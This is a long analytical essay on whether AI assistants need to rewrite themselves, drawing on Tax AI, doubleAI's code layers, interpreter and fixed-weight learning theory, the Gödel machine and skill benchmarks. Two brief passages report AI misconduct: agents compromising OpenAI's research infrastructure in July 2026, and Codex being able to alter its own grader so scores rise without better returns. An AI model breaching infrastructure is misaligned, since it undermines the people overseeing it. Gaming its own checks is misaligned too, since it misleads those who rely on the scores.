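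ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. At OpenAI, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

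People at both companies also still choose the goals. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, was more optimistic in the same article and thought the solutions exist and only need refining. The case for leaving new algorithms to developers doesn't depend on which of them is right. If people have to supply the important ideas, they can keep doing so at a company, and AI will help them test those ideas sooner.

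A new idea then goes through several checks before it reaches a user. Researchers at OpenAI design an improvement, write tests for it, try it at larger scale, and watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. If it works, they add it to the training of a main model, and people decide whether to release the result. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it can merge. The company later found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The user's assistant takes no part in this process and runs on the better version after the update.

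### Corrections from accountants

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of development for a product that does office work. OpenAI built the product, Tax AI, with Thrive Holdings, a company that buys and runs businesses. Accountants upload a client's documents, and Tax AI drafts the tax return. In its first tax season, it processed 7,000 returns for firms in Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms.

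One example is the field for "fair rental days" on the form for rented property. Suppose Tax AI keeps leaving it blank and accountants keep filling it in. The system records what Tax AI proposed, what the accountant changed and what was filed, then groups similar corrections. Once a review confirms that a repeated correction points to a real fault, the fault becomes a task for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with sample documents and the right answers. Codex looks for the cause. Perhaps the program has no place to store the number or takes it from the wrong document. Codex edits the code, checks that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken, and submits the change to the engineers.

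Accountants decided what was correct on each return and approved the filing. Codex diagnosed faults and worked out fixes, but only in the part of the product that reads documents and transfers their contents to tax forms. Engineers made the architecture and product decisions and decided what to ship, and cases with ambiguous evidence went back to the product team.

The best-known result is that the share of returns on which Tax AI filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly rose from 25% to 86% in six weeks. A return with a quarter of its fields wrong would therefore count as a success. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光“自进化”AI！6周准确率翻三倍，Bug全自己修* (2026), a Chinese news article, mistakenly presents these percentages as accuracy and says that nobody rewrote any code, when Codex did.

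The share of returns that pass such a threshold only loosely limits the average share of correct fields. If 25% of returns passed at launch, that average could have been as low as 0.25 × 75%, or about 19%, if the passing returns only just passed and the rest had nothing right. It could have been as high as about 81% if the passing returns were perfect and the rest only just failed. By the same reasoning, the average six weeks later was between about 65% and 97%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the headline figures alone whether the average rose. It almost certainly did, because the shares of returns with 90% and 100% of fields correct also went up, and Tax AI was taking on harder returns at the same time.

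It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from Codex, because Srinivasan and colleagues report no comparison with a version that only people maintained, and rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight". Codex could also propose changes to the automatic grader when the grader counted harmless differences as errors. This is sensible, but a score can then rise without any tax return getting better, so somebody has to check. Both companies also have a financial interest in the result. OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings, and ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings* notes that Thrive Capital, which set up Thrive Holdings, is a major investor in OpenAI.

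Even with these reservations, the case is evidence against the premise that nobody outside an assistant can repair it in time. The product handled thousands of returns, and its developers, with an AI doing much of the programming, fixed recurring faults within the same tax season. However, many accountants had run into the faults they fixed.

### An agent inside a training run

Codex changed the code around a model. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, 2026) describes an agent that changed the model, including its architecture. Changing the model itself is the deepest of the five levels, and the one where supporters of self-rewriting have had the least evidence.

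In ordinary training, people choose the architecture, the mix of data and the rule for updating the weights beforehand, and only the weights change. doubleAI gave an AI agent access to a network that was still training. The agent examined the network's internal activity, looked for things the network was failing to learn, and tried to fix them by changing the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. Often it wrote a small program and inserted it into the network as a new layer, which the company calls a *code layer*.

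Ordinary training can't produce a new algorithm, because it adjusts weights in small steps and small steps don't lead to a program. It also tends to produce shortcuts that work only on the training data, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. On a set of classical algorithm problems, a network trained in the usual way could handle problems of the sizes it had trained on but often failed at sizes in between. It might, for example, sort lists of 10 and 20 items but not lists of 15. Training for twice as long didn't solve the problem. Accuracy at the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79% with code layers that the agent added during training.

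In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it acted on. It used a code layer that read its own internal activity, and its accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. Here the model literally modified its own architecture, which goes further than the edits Fan and colleagues' model made to its own weights.

This does not show that a personal assistant should do the same while it works. The agent could tell whether a change had helped because algorithm problems and competition questions have known answers. An assistant that redesigned its network after a complaint about a flight would have only that complaint to go on, and no quick way to find out whether it had become worse at writing letters. A company can run thousands of tests before it releases an altered network. If code layers prove useful for office work, developers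 can grow them during training and ship them to everyone, as one would expect from Drexler's argument. doubleAI predicts that models will redesign themselves while people set only the goal and the rules, but in the experiments the company also chose the networks and the problems.

### Needs that only one user has

Drexler's arithmetic works for mistakes that many users share. But he limited the advantage of pooled learning to agents with "similar tasks", which leaves room for a serious objection. When only one person has a need, as with the family shop's home-made stock tracker, *N* is 1, however many customers the company has.

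In the tax system, a correction became a task for Codex only if it kept recurring and passed a review. That rule keeps Codex from rewriting a product to suit one accountant's unusual habit, but it also means the code will never accommodate that habit. Even a change that many users need can take weeks, while a parent whose partner stops doing the school run on a Friday needs the assistant to work differently by Monday.

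In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander raised a related doubt about tasks with few past examples to pool, which people manage with common sense and by learning as they go. Drexler agreed that such tasks may need new architectures that can learn "on the fly". But a company can develop an architecture that learns quickly and then leave it unchanged, so Drexler concedes the need for lasting learning without conceding that the assistant must design the way it learns.

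For most individual needs there is a simpler answer, which is to store them as data. Let *f* be the program that all users share, and *d* the notes, files and skills that one user's assistant has saved. Given a request *x*, the assistant does

*f*(*x*, *d*).

Developers improve *f* for everybody, while the assistant can change *d* for one person within seconds. Two users with the same *f* can therefore get entirely different behaviour. Tax AI already works partly this way, because accountants can upload notes about a client along with the documents. Sacra, an investment-research site, describes the same arrangement in Claude, where stored projects, memory and skills provide context and instructions for recurring work.

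The data can include procedures, even ones the assistant wrote itself, such as a skill for checking the shop's orders every evening. The design remains fixed when the assistant adds a skill, though supporters of self-rewriting might say this supports their view, and in a sense it does.

Storing a user's needs as data fails when *f* has no way to use what is in *d*. If Tax AI's code has no field for rental days, it can't put the number on the form, even if *d* contains a note that a client rented out a flat for 200 days. A general assistant that reads free text has fewer gaps of this kind than a tax program, but lost messages are one of them. In such cases the objection holds until a developer fixes the fault.

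AI may shorten that wait. Fixing a rare fault used to cost a company more than it was worth, because engineers' time was expensive. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The supervising engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and the company had long put off work like it. If repairs become this cheap, a developer's agent could write one for a single customer, provided that the customer reported the fault and let the agent see enough of the system to find it. The developer would then have to maintain many slightly different versions, so it might prefer a general fix.

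The objection is weakest for the learning algorithm, because people's needs differ much less at that level. The parent and the shopkeeper need their assistants to know different things, but both would benefit from an assistant that learned more from each correction. Human assistants who work for very different employers don't need different kinds of brain. If present learning algorithms are too weak, nearly every user will have the same problem, and shared problems are the ones a central developer is best placed to notice and fix.

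### When the developer is also an AI

When a copy of Claude at Anthropic improves the copy on a user's phone, the change belongs to the development loop, but one could also say that the assistant has rewritten itself. Drexler anticipated this, and thought it might be natural to speak of self-modification when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system. The answer therefore depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. The companies also differ, according to ABC News, with some counting any AI contribution to improving models as recursive self-improvement and others reserving the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously.

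Tax AI is a borderline case. As in MOSS, an outside coding agent improves the system in response to its mistakes. But MOSS repairs one user's assistant and asks that user for approval, whereas many firms share Tax AI and engineers decide which changes to ship. Under the terminology used here, Tax AI therefore belongs to the development loop, although OpenAI uses "self-improving" in its title.

A central developer can compare evidence from many users and test a change before anyone depends on it, but a bad change that passes the tests will reach everybody at once. A central process is also easier to stop. After OpenAI found in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Pausing a million assistants would have been harder if each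 had been rewriting itself on its owner's computer. But the incident happened inside a development process that people were supervising, so keeping the rewriting at the company doesn't guarantee safety.

Whether an assistant *must* rewrite itself depends mostly on how quickly failures are repaired and whether developers can see them. Faster development speeds up repairs, but it doesn't help with faults that appear only in one person's messages, unless that person lets the company's software read them. If users allowed this, and a company's AI rewrote each customer's assistant overnight based on that customer's complaints, supporters of self-rewriting would have nearly everything they asked for. Users probably wouldn't care whether the assistant or the company's AI had made a change, unless it went wrong and somebody had to undo it.

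## What theory says about fixed and self-rewriting programs

A program that rewrites itself can't do anything that is impossible for every fixed program, so that is not a reason to avoid leaving new algorithms to developers. The explanation goes back to the 1930s, when Alan Turing described a *universal machine*, which has a single, unchanging set of rules. It reads a description of any other machine, along with that machine's input, and produces the same output that machine would. Programmers use the same idea in *interpreters*, which are programs that read other programs and carry out their instructions.

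### A fixed program can run a changing one

Suppose an assistant consists of four instructions, and the third can change the first:

```
1  set hour to 9
2  book a flight at hour
3  if the user complains, replace line 1 with "set hour to 11"
4  wait for the next trip, then go to line 1
```

This program modifies itself. The following interpreter runs it without ever changing its own instructions:

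```
lines = the four instructions above, stored as text
n = 1
repeat forever:
    order = lines[n]
    n = n + 1
    if order is "set hour to H":
        hour = H
    if order is "book a flight at hour":
        book(hour)
    if order is "if the user complains, replace line K with T":
        if complaint(): lines[K] = T
    if order is "wait for the next trip, then go to line K":
        wait(); n = K
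```

On the first trip, the interpreter sets the hour to 9 and books a flight that clashes with the school run. The user complains, so the interpreter overwrites the first entry in its list. On the next trip, it reads the new entry and books a flight at 11. The interpreter treats the other program's code as data, like a list of phone numbers.

This interpreter handles only four kinds of instruction, but a universal one handles enough kinds to express any program. Here a person thought of the replacement line in advance, but an assistant that worked out its own replacements would need some procedure for doing so, and the universal interpreter could run that procedure too.

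Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compared an abstract computer that has a fixed program with one that stores its program in memory, where the program can change. The first can imitate the second by using its fixed program as an interpreter, which is slower because it has to look up each instruction before carrying it out. Cook and Reckhow proved that the two computers differ in speed by no more than a constant factor. If the factor were ten, a one-second calculation would take at most ten seconds and a one-hour calculation at most ten hours.

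A laptop's processor is also a fixed interpreter. An assistant that rewrote all its software would still run on unchanging circuits, so whether it counts as fixed or self-rewriting depends on whether one looks at the hardware or the software. The dispute about assistants therefore can't depend on what the two kinds of program can compute.

### Learning with fixed weights

The networks that modelled the prefrontal cortex kept learning after researchers froze their connection weights. Cotter and Conwell had already proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990) that this is possible for *recurrent* networks, in which signals can travel in loops. A recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the behaviour of a network that learns by changing its weights. The theorem applied to most networks and learning algorithms in use at the time.

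Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, show how the conversion works for one connection. Let its weight be *w*, and let some rule update the weight from the connection's input *x*, its output *y* and the error *δ*:

*w*′ = *f*(*x*, *y*, *δ*, *w*).

A small network that computes the same function can replace the rule *f*, with its output fed back into it so that the value of *w* circulates as a signal. A unit that multiplies *x* by this signal then replaces the original connection. The signal changes with each example, as the original weight did, but the weights of the new, larger network stay constant and encode the learning rule.

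Researchers could design such networks by hand, as Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) did in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*. In the 2001 experiments, the researchers instead found the learning rule by training. They regarded a recurrent network with random weights as a very inefficient learner that ordinary gradient descent could improve if the training covered a whole family of problems. In the simplest family, the network received two true-or-false inputs and had to predict the output of a hidden rule, which was one of the sixteen possible rules, such as "and" or "or". The network received the correct answer to each example one step late, and the hidden rule changed after every 256 examples.

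After training, the network could learn a new rule from about ten examples without changing its weights. A larger version learned quadratic functions with six unknown coefficients from 30 to 35 examples. A *long short-term memory* network, whose cells can hold a value for a long time, was the only design tested that succeeded on every family.

The network's memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the sixteen rules, so the network had learned to identify which of these familiar rules applied. This is a learning algorithm, but a narrow one, and it would probably fail on another kind of rule, such as one that depends on the previous example.

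### What happens in a context window

Current language models are *transformers*. Their central operation, *attention*, combines information from different parts of the text, drawing most on the parts that best match the current one. *In-context learning* can therefore be a learning algorithm that runs on fixed weights, and theorists have worked out which algorithm it could be in simple cases.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual test case. The prompt contains examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule *y* = *w* · *x*, then a new case *x*\*. Suppose a learner starts with *w* = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate *η*. It arrives at *w* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so its prediction is

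*w* · *x*\* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*\*).

A simple form of attention computes exactly this. It compares the new case with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its case matches the new one. For example, if taxi rides of 1 and 2 miles took 3 and 6 minutes, then with *η* = 0.2 the prediction for a 3-mile ride is 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 3 + 6 × 2 × 3) = 9 minutes. The learned value, three minutes per mile, exists only in the network's activity.

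Training can produce a better algorithm than this simple step. If training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a model can learn to rescale them, which lets it learn faster from typical prompts. The learned algorithm reflects its training examples, so an assistant might learn quickly from ordinary corrections but slowly from a user with unusual habits.

Earlier theorists had designed a separate attention module for each algorithm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, proved that one frozen two-layer module can emulate all of them. The prompt contains the numbers that define the algorithm, so changing those numbers changes which algorithm the module runs. Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, proved that a fixed transformer will carry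 out a combination of simple subprograms when their prompts are joined. They describe prompts as programs and the transformer as their interpreter, the same arrangement as Turing's.

Others have built actual computers this way. According to *Loom* (2026), one researcher fitted an interpreter for WebAssembly, a language that web browsers run, into a seven-layer transformer. *Loom* itself presents a transformer whose weights don't depend on the program it runs.

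These proofs have conditions that matter for an assistant. The module that Hu and colleagues describe can run only algorithms that a piece of attention could carry out. Its prompts are also made of numbers rather than English. Describing a single piece of attention that works on lists of 64 numbers takes 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288 numbers, which the prompt repeats for every item of input. *DeepThink* (2026) points out that such an emulator is fixed only once its designer has chosen the class of algorithms, the accuracy and the maximum number of steps to combine. More ambitious algorithms need larger transformers. In *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, Wu, Su and colleagues constructed a transformer that trains another neural network entirely within its own activity. It needs (2*N* + 4)*L* layers to simulate *L* steps of training for a network with *N* layers, so a hundred steps for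 a four-layer network would take 1,200 layers.

Most of these results also show only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) is interesting because in this case training did find something new. The researchers first taught a transformer to imitate gradient descent step by step. They then rewarded only the correct final answer and let the steps change. The transformer switched to a faster method called Heavy Ball, which carries over part of each step into the next:

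*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*w*ₜ) + *β*(*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁).

Mathematicians already knew this method, and the result covers only linear problems and a simplified form of attention. Still, the network learned a better learning algorithm than the one it had been given. It acquired this algorithm during training, under an update rule that people had chosen, and could then use it with its weights fixed.

### Speed and data

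A supporter of self-rewriting can accept all this and still object that a fixed program that could do the job in principle is no use if it takes a million years or needs a million complaints from users to learn it.

The objection about speed is strong. Leonid Levin's *universal search* is a fixed program that searches for the solution to any problem whose answer is easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the time. If a program of *l* bits could solve the problem in *t* steps, the search takes roughly 2ˡ × *t* steps. For a program of 3,322 bits, about the length of 415 typed characters, 2ˡ is around 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Theorists can call the search optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but an assistant that relied on it would be too slow to book a flight.

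Marcus Hutter designed a fixed program with a better guarantee, as Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*. Apart from a fixed start-up time, it solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves that problem. But the start-up time may be enormous, and the program can't reduce it because its design can't change.

Self-rewriting helps less with a shortage of data. In the experiment with sixteen hidden rules, two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a learner can be sure of the rule only after seeing all four. If the examples come at random, this takes

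4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 8.3

examples on average. The fixed-weight network needed about ten, so an ideal learner that rewrote itself could have saved only one or two. An assistant's learning may be much further from the ideal than this, in which case a better algorithm would save many complaints. But no algorithm can extract the date of a rehearsal from emails that don't contain it.

### The Gödel machine

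Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the most rigorous attempt to get rid of those huge constants. Its goal is a *utility function*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*_μ[ Σ *r*(*τ*) | *s*, *Env* ], where *τ* runs from the present to *T*.

Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its program, and *Env* is the state of its environment. The machine receives a reward *r*(*τ*) at each moment *τ* until its life ends at *T*. *E*_μ is the expected value, given what the designers know about how the environment behaves. An assistant might earn a point for each booking the user keeps and lose one for each booking the user has to change.

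The starting program, *p*, has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any existing assistant. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the resources that computing uses, the environment and the whole of *p*. It tries *proof techniques*, short programs that generate proofs. In round *i*, it runs each technique *w* with an assigned probability *P*(*w*) of at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ*P*(*w*) steps. Techniques with higher probability get more time, and every technique eventually runs. The instructions for extending a proof can add only valid steps.

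A technique can also write a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite *p*. The machine runs it only after proving that

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)].

The *switchbit* is 1 if the machine runs *switchprog* at time *t*₁ and 0 if it keeps running *p*. The symbol ⊕ means the same state with *switchbit* set to the value shown. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes a moment. Once the machine has its proof, *switchprog* may rewrite any of the software, including the proof search. It may even change the utility function, provided the change is better according to the old one.

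Continuing to run *p* includes continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite would add 50 points of utility over the rest of the machine's life. If further searching would find a rewrite that adds 80, and the delay would lose 10, then continuing adds 70 and the inequality is false. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal". If the axioms are consistent, making the change has a higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative the search might produce. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite or become good at its job. "Optimal" is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof search.

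Nobody could use this design for a personal assistant today. Its developers would need axioms about the user strong enough to prove that new code would lead to fewer complaints. In reply to similar doubts, Schmidhuber points out that axioms can state probabilities, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the world. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and a proof about the user's reactions is unreliable if its assumptions about the user are wrong.

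Finding the proof is also difficult. The initial search has its own constant, 1/*P*(*w*), similar to the one in Levin's search. The machine can shrink this constant by rewriting the search, but it first has to find a proof with the slow search. Schmidhuber thought some useful proofs would be short, such as a proof that it's worth doubling the speed of a subroutine. He left open which theorems to build in so that the machine needn't start from scratch. Yampolskiy describes the Gödel machine as a variant of Levin's approach, which he considers infeasible in practice. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, so the lack of suitable axioms is probably the greater obstacle now.

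The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be about useful rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that people can't do much in such cases either. But people adopt improvements without proof all the time, by trying them and keeping what works. MOSS, the system that repairs assistants' source code, also relies on trials.

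One of Schmidhuber's examples is close to a personal assistant's work. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine proves that leaving for the supermarket now is better than staying in, so it rewrites its policy to include the trip and leaves the details of the route for later. An ordinary assistant would just plan the trip. So some of what this theory counts as self-rewriting is only the improvised planning of level 1.

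### Limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy's survey lists many reasons, of varying strength, to doubt that a program could keep getting better at rewriting itself forever. If it could, a slow start might not matter.

The most general argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The original program made the modification, so it could solve the problem all along. Hence no program can give itself a new ability. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might do after changing itself, which makes it nearly the same as the argument from interpreters. It does not rule out that a program could change itself to solve the problem a thousand times faster, or to solve it using information that arrives later.

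A result by Matt Mahoney limits how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself in isolation. The millionth version depends only on the first version and the number of rewrites, so anyone with the first version could recreate it from the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down. In general, *n* rewrites can add only about log₂ *n* bits of information. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge. But an assistant isn't isolated, since it gets new information from every email. A program can also gain skill with little outside information, as AlphaGo Zero did when it became extremely strong at Go with little more than the rules.

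Other theorems limit how well programs can be checked. By *Rice's theorem*, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being intelligent. By *Löb's theorem*, a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, which makes it hard for a program to prove that a successor that reasons in the same way can be trusted. Schmidhuber answers that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. This answer is convincing for practical purposes.

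Yampolskiy's more ordinary worries seem more relevant to an assistant. A change that makes a system better at one task often makes it worse at another, so it may be unclear whether the new version is better overall. Small errors that do no immediate harm can build up over many versions until the system fails. The gains from each rewrite can also shrink quickly. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first attempt, 3% faster on the second and hardly any faster after that.

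These limits apply mainly to improvement that continues without end, which an assistant doesn't need in order to match a competent person. They don't prevent an assistant from repairing a fault in its own harness.

### Whether people can improve without limit

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall asks whether a mind with enough learning ability can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached that level. If competent people do have an unlimited capacity for self-improvement, a software assistant might need it too.

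Animals suggest that there may not be such a level. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Attempts to build self-improving programs have also hit limits. The best known, AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. There is also a general reason to expect a ceiling. To learn quickly, a learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and it will then have trouble learning things that don't fit the kinds it favours.

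Hall found the example of science more persuasive. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, grow old and die, but the scientific community replaces its assumptions and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Hall concluded that the community can improve without limit and that the average individual may fall just short of being able to. This is partly speculation, especially where Hall uses IQ scores to estimate who is above the threshold. If Hall is right, though, human office assistants do their work well without an ability that only a community of researchers has.

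Hall drew a similar conclusion about machines, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". AI learned to program early, contrary to his prediction, but he was right that a secretary's skills are separate from the ability to redesign a mind, whichever comes first.

### Source code and text

The idea of an interpreter also helps test Cai and colleagues' claim that source code is a strictly wider medium than text. The claim is true of an assistant that can only read and write messages, but OpenClaw, the assistant they used, has a *shell tool* that lets the model type commands to the computer as a programmer would.

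With such a tool, a skill can tell the model to write a program, save it and run it. The model and the shell together act as an interpreter, with the skill as its code. If the assistant also has permission to edit its own files, a skill can tell it to replace part of its harness and restart. MOSS similarly relies on text to set off changes to the source code. It adds a paragraph to the system prompt that points the model to a document about the repair commands, and the model starts a repair by typing one of them into its shell. For an assistant with these permissions, text and code can each bring about whatever the other can, so code is not a *strictly* wider medium.

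Cai and colleagues are right if the model lacks the permissions. When the harness confines the model's commands to a closed-off part of the computer, no note can repair a fault outside it. But the developers and the user decide who may edit which files, and that decision has nothing to do with what text can express. MOSS also restricts the assistant. The assistant runs in a *container*, a sealed package of software, and a separate program outside it swaps in the repaired version, because a program that has shut down can't start its own replacement.

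Code inside the harness still has an advantage in timing. The assistant could use its shell to set up a script that checks every five minutes for misfiled messages, like the sister's message that ended up in the plumber's conversation. The script would run without relying on the model's memory and would find the message, but possibly only after the assistant had sent the plumber a reply meant for the sister.

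## What self-written skills and code have added in experiments

An assistant with permission to edit its own files can in principle give itself any skill or repair, but only if it can write a good one. The value of that permission depends on whether agents do better with what they write for themselves, and on whether a person could have written the same thing. Researchers who test skills usually include some written by human experts for comparison, but those who test changes to source code mostly have not included human-written changes.

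### Skills written before the first attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks selected from 400 submissions. One task is to build an Excel pivot table, and another is to find river stations at risk of flooding. Each task has fixed data and an automatic test that the agent either passes or fails. The task contributors also supplied skills, from public collections or their own experience. A skill could describe a way to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answer, and the task never specified which skill to use.

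Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the 14 office tasks, the rate rose from 40.5% to 53.0%. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the probability distribution US government hydrologists use and the steps for computing it, they passed 68.5% of the time. But agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed.

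Li and colleagues also had the agents in three of the combinations write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task, explored its environment and wrote skills for that type of task, but was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills instead of the human-written ones.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
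|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with the self-written skills than with none. To find out why, the researchers read some of the runs with the most extreme differences. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions took place within one trial, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. In one such run, the agent had already produced a correct file but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

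When agents did read the skills, they could repeat mistakes in them. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres, and both agents that used it got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example. The clearest success for a self-written skill is also poor evidence, because its author had worked inside the graded environment and listed the items the test would check.

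These findings don't fully explain the drop. A skill that the agent never opens should not change the score, yet Codex and Gemini lost more than 11 points. Even if the few missing runs were all counted as failures, they would explain only about one point of the drop with Codex and three with Gemini. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skills an agent writes before trying the task don't help, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

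### Skills written after a success

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that self-written skills beat human-written ones on part of the same benchmark. The system first attempted each task without any skills. If it got a usable record of a successful attempt, it turned the record into a skill that covered the procedure, the file formats and the ways the task could go wrong. Only 8% of the skills included tests for their code, and the system repaired those skills until they passed. The rest had to pass weaker checks, such as a trial run. The agent then attempted the same task five more times with the skill installed.

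The agent managed to write a skill for 47 of the 75 tasks in the study, and the well-known result covers only those 47. The middle row of this table was calculated from the other two by subtraction.

| Tasks | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 with a self-written skill | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| The other 28 | about 0% | none available | about 24% |
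| All 75 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

For example, human skills averaged 59.67% on all 75 tasks and 81.17% on the 47, so on the other 28 they averaged

(75 × 59.67 − 47 × 81.17) / 28 ≈ 23.6%.

The same sum for an agent with no skills is almost exactly zero. So the self-written skills were for jobs the agent could already do at least some of the time, and they made it more reliable. It had no success to learn from on jobs it could not do at all, but skills written by people sometimes let it complete them.

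This largely removes the conflict with Li and colleagues' results. Their agents wrote skills before attempting any task and didn't test them, and the scores covered every task. MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills after a success and checked them, and its best figure leaves out the tasks it had failed. It was also retested on the same task that each skill came from. Lin and colleagues accept that this retesting may overstate the gains. They inspected the skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folders or ranges of numbers from the original run.

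Self-written skills helped on one controller task and hurt on another. For a car's cruise control, the agent succeeded in two of five attempts without a skill and in all five with a skill that recorded the control equation, tuning advice and the required file format. For a heating system, the skill recorded a calibration method that had worked once but was sensitive to noise, and the success rate fell from 80% to 20%.

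A personal assistant repeats some jobs almost exactly, such as filing the same expense report every month. For these jobs, notes on last month's success are just what it needs, and the retest is a fair model of the work. The skills also saved time on the 47 tasks, where a typical attempt took 435 seconds with a self-written skill and 729 seconds without one. Writing the skill took about 364,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and each later attempt used about 80,000 fewer than an attempt without skills. At that rate, a skill has saved more tokens by its fifth use than it took to write.

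The advantage over human experts did not carry over to a separate benchmark with 100 examples of 20 kinds of task. The same agent scored 43% there with no skills, 48% with skills it wrote itself and 72% with skills written by humans.

### Looking up how other people do it

An agent that has never succeeded at a job can still read about it on the web. *SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which the official skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote skills with and without web access. Agents using the skills written without web access scored 1.4 points below agents with no skills, which agrees with the SkillsBench result. When the tools had web access, agents using their skills scored 5.5 points above agents with no skills. The better of the two tools was still about 14 points behind human experts.

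The researchers thought that web pages mix reusable methods with local details, and that a request leaves out much of what a good skill has to cover. In their example, a request to plan a seven-day family trip to Europe, SkillAlchemy treats the length of the trip, the type of traveller and the destination as variables. It then generates questions that change one variable at a time, for instance by replacing the family with a solo traveller while keeping the destination and dates the same. If the sources recommend different steps in the two cases, the skill has to make those steps depend on who is travelling.

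Next, the system decides how far to trust each piece of advice. It makes a procedure a general instruction only if a source says that the procedure applies broadly, or if sources agree on it across different situations. If a procedure has support from only one situation, the system uses it as an example. It drops advice that lacks support or that contradicts other advice with no way to settle the matter. It then writes the skill file.

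On all 87 tasks, with four combinations of agent and model, the average pass rates were as follows.

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
| Anthropic's skill writer, with web access | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's skill writer, with web access | 42.2% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.2% |
| Human experts | 54.4% |
| SkillAlchemy | 55.8% |

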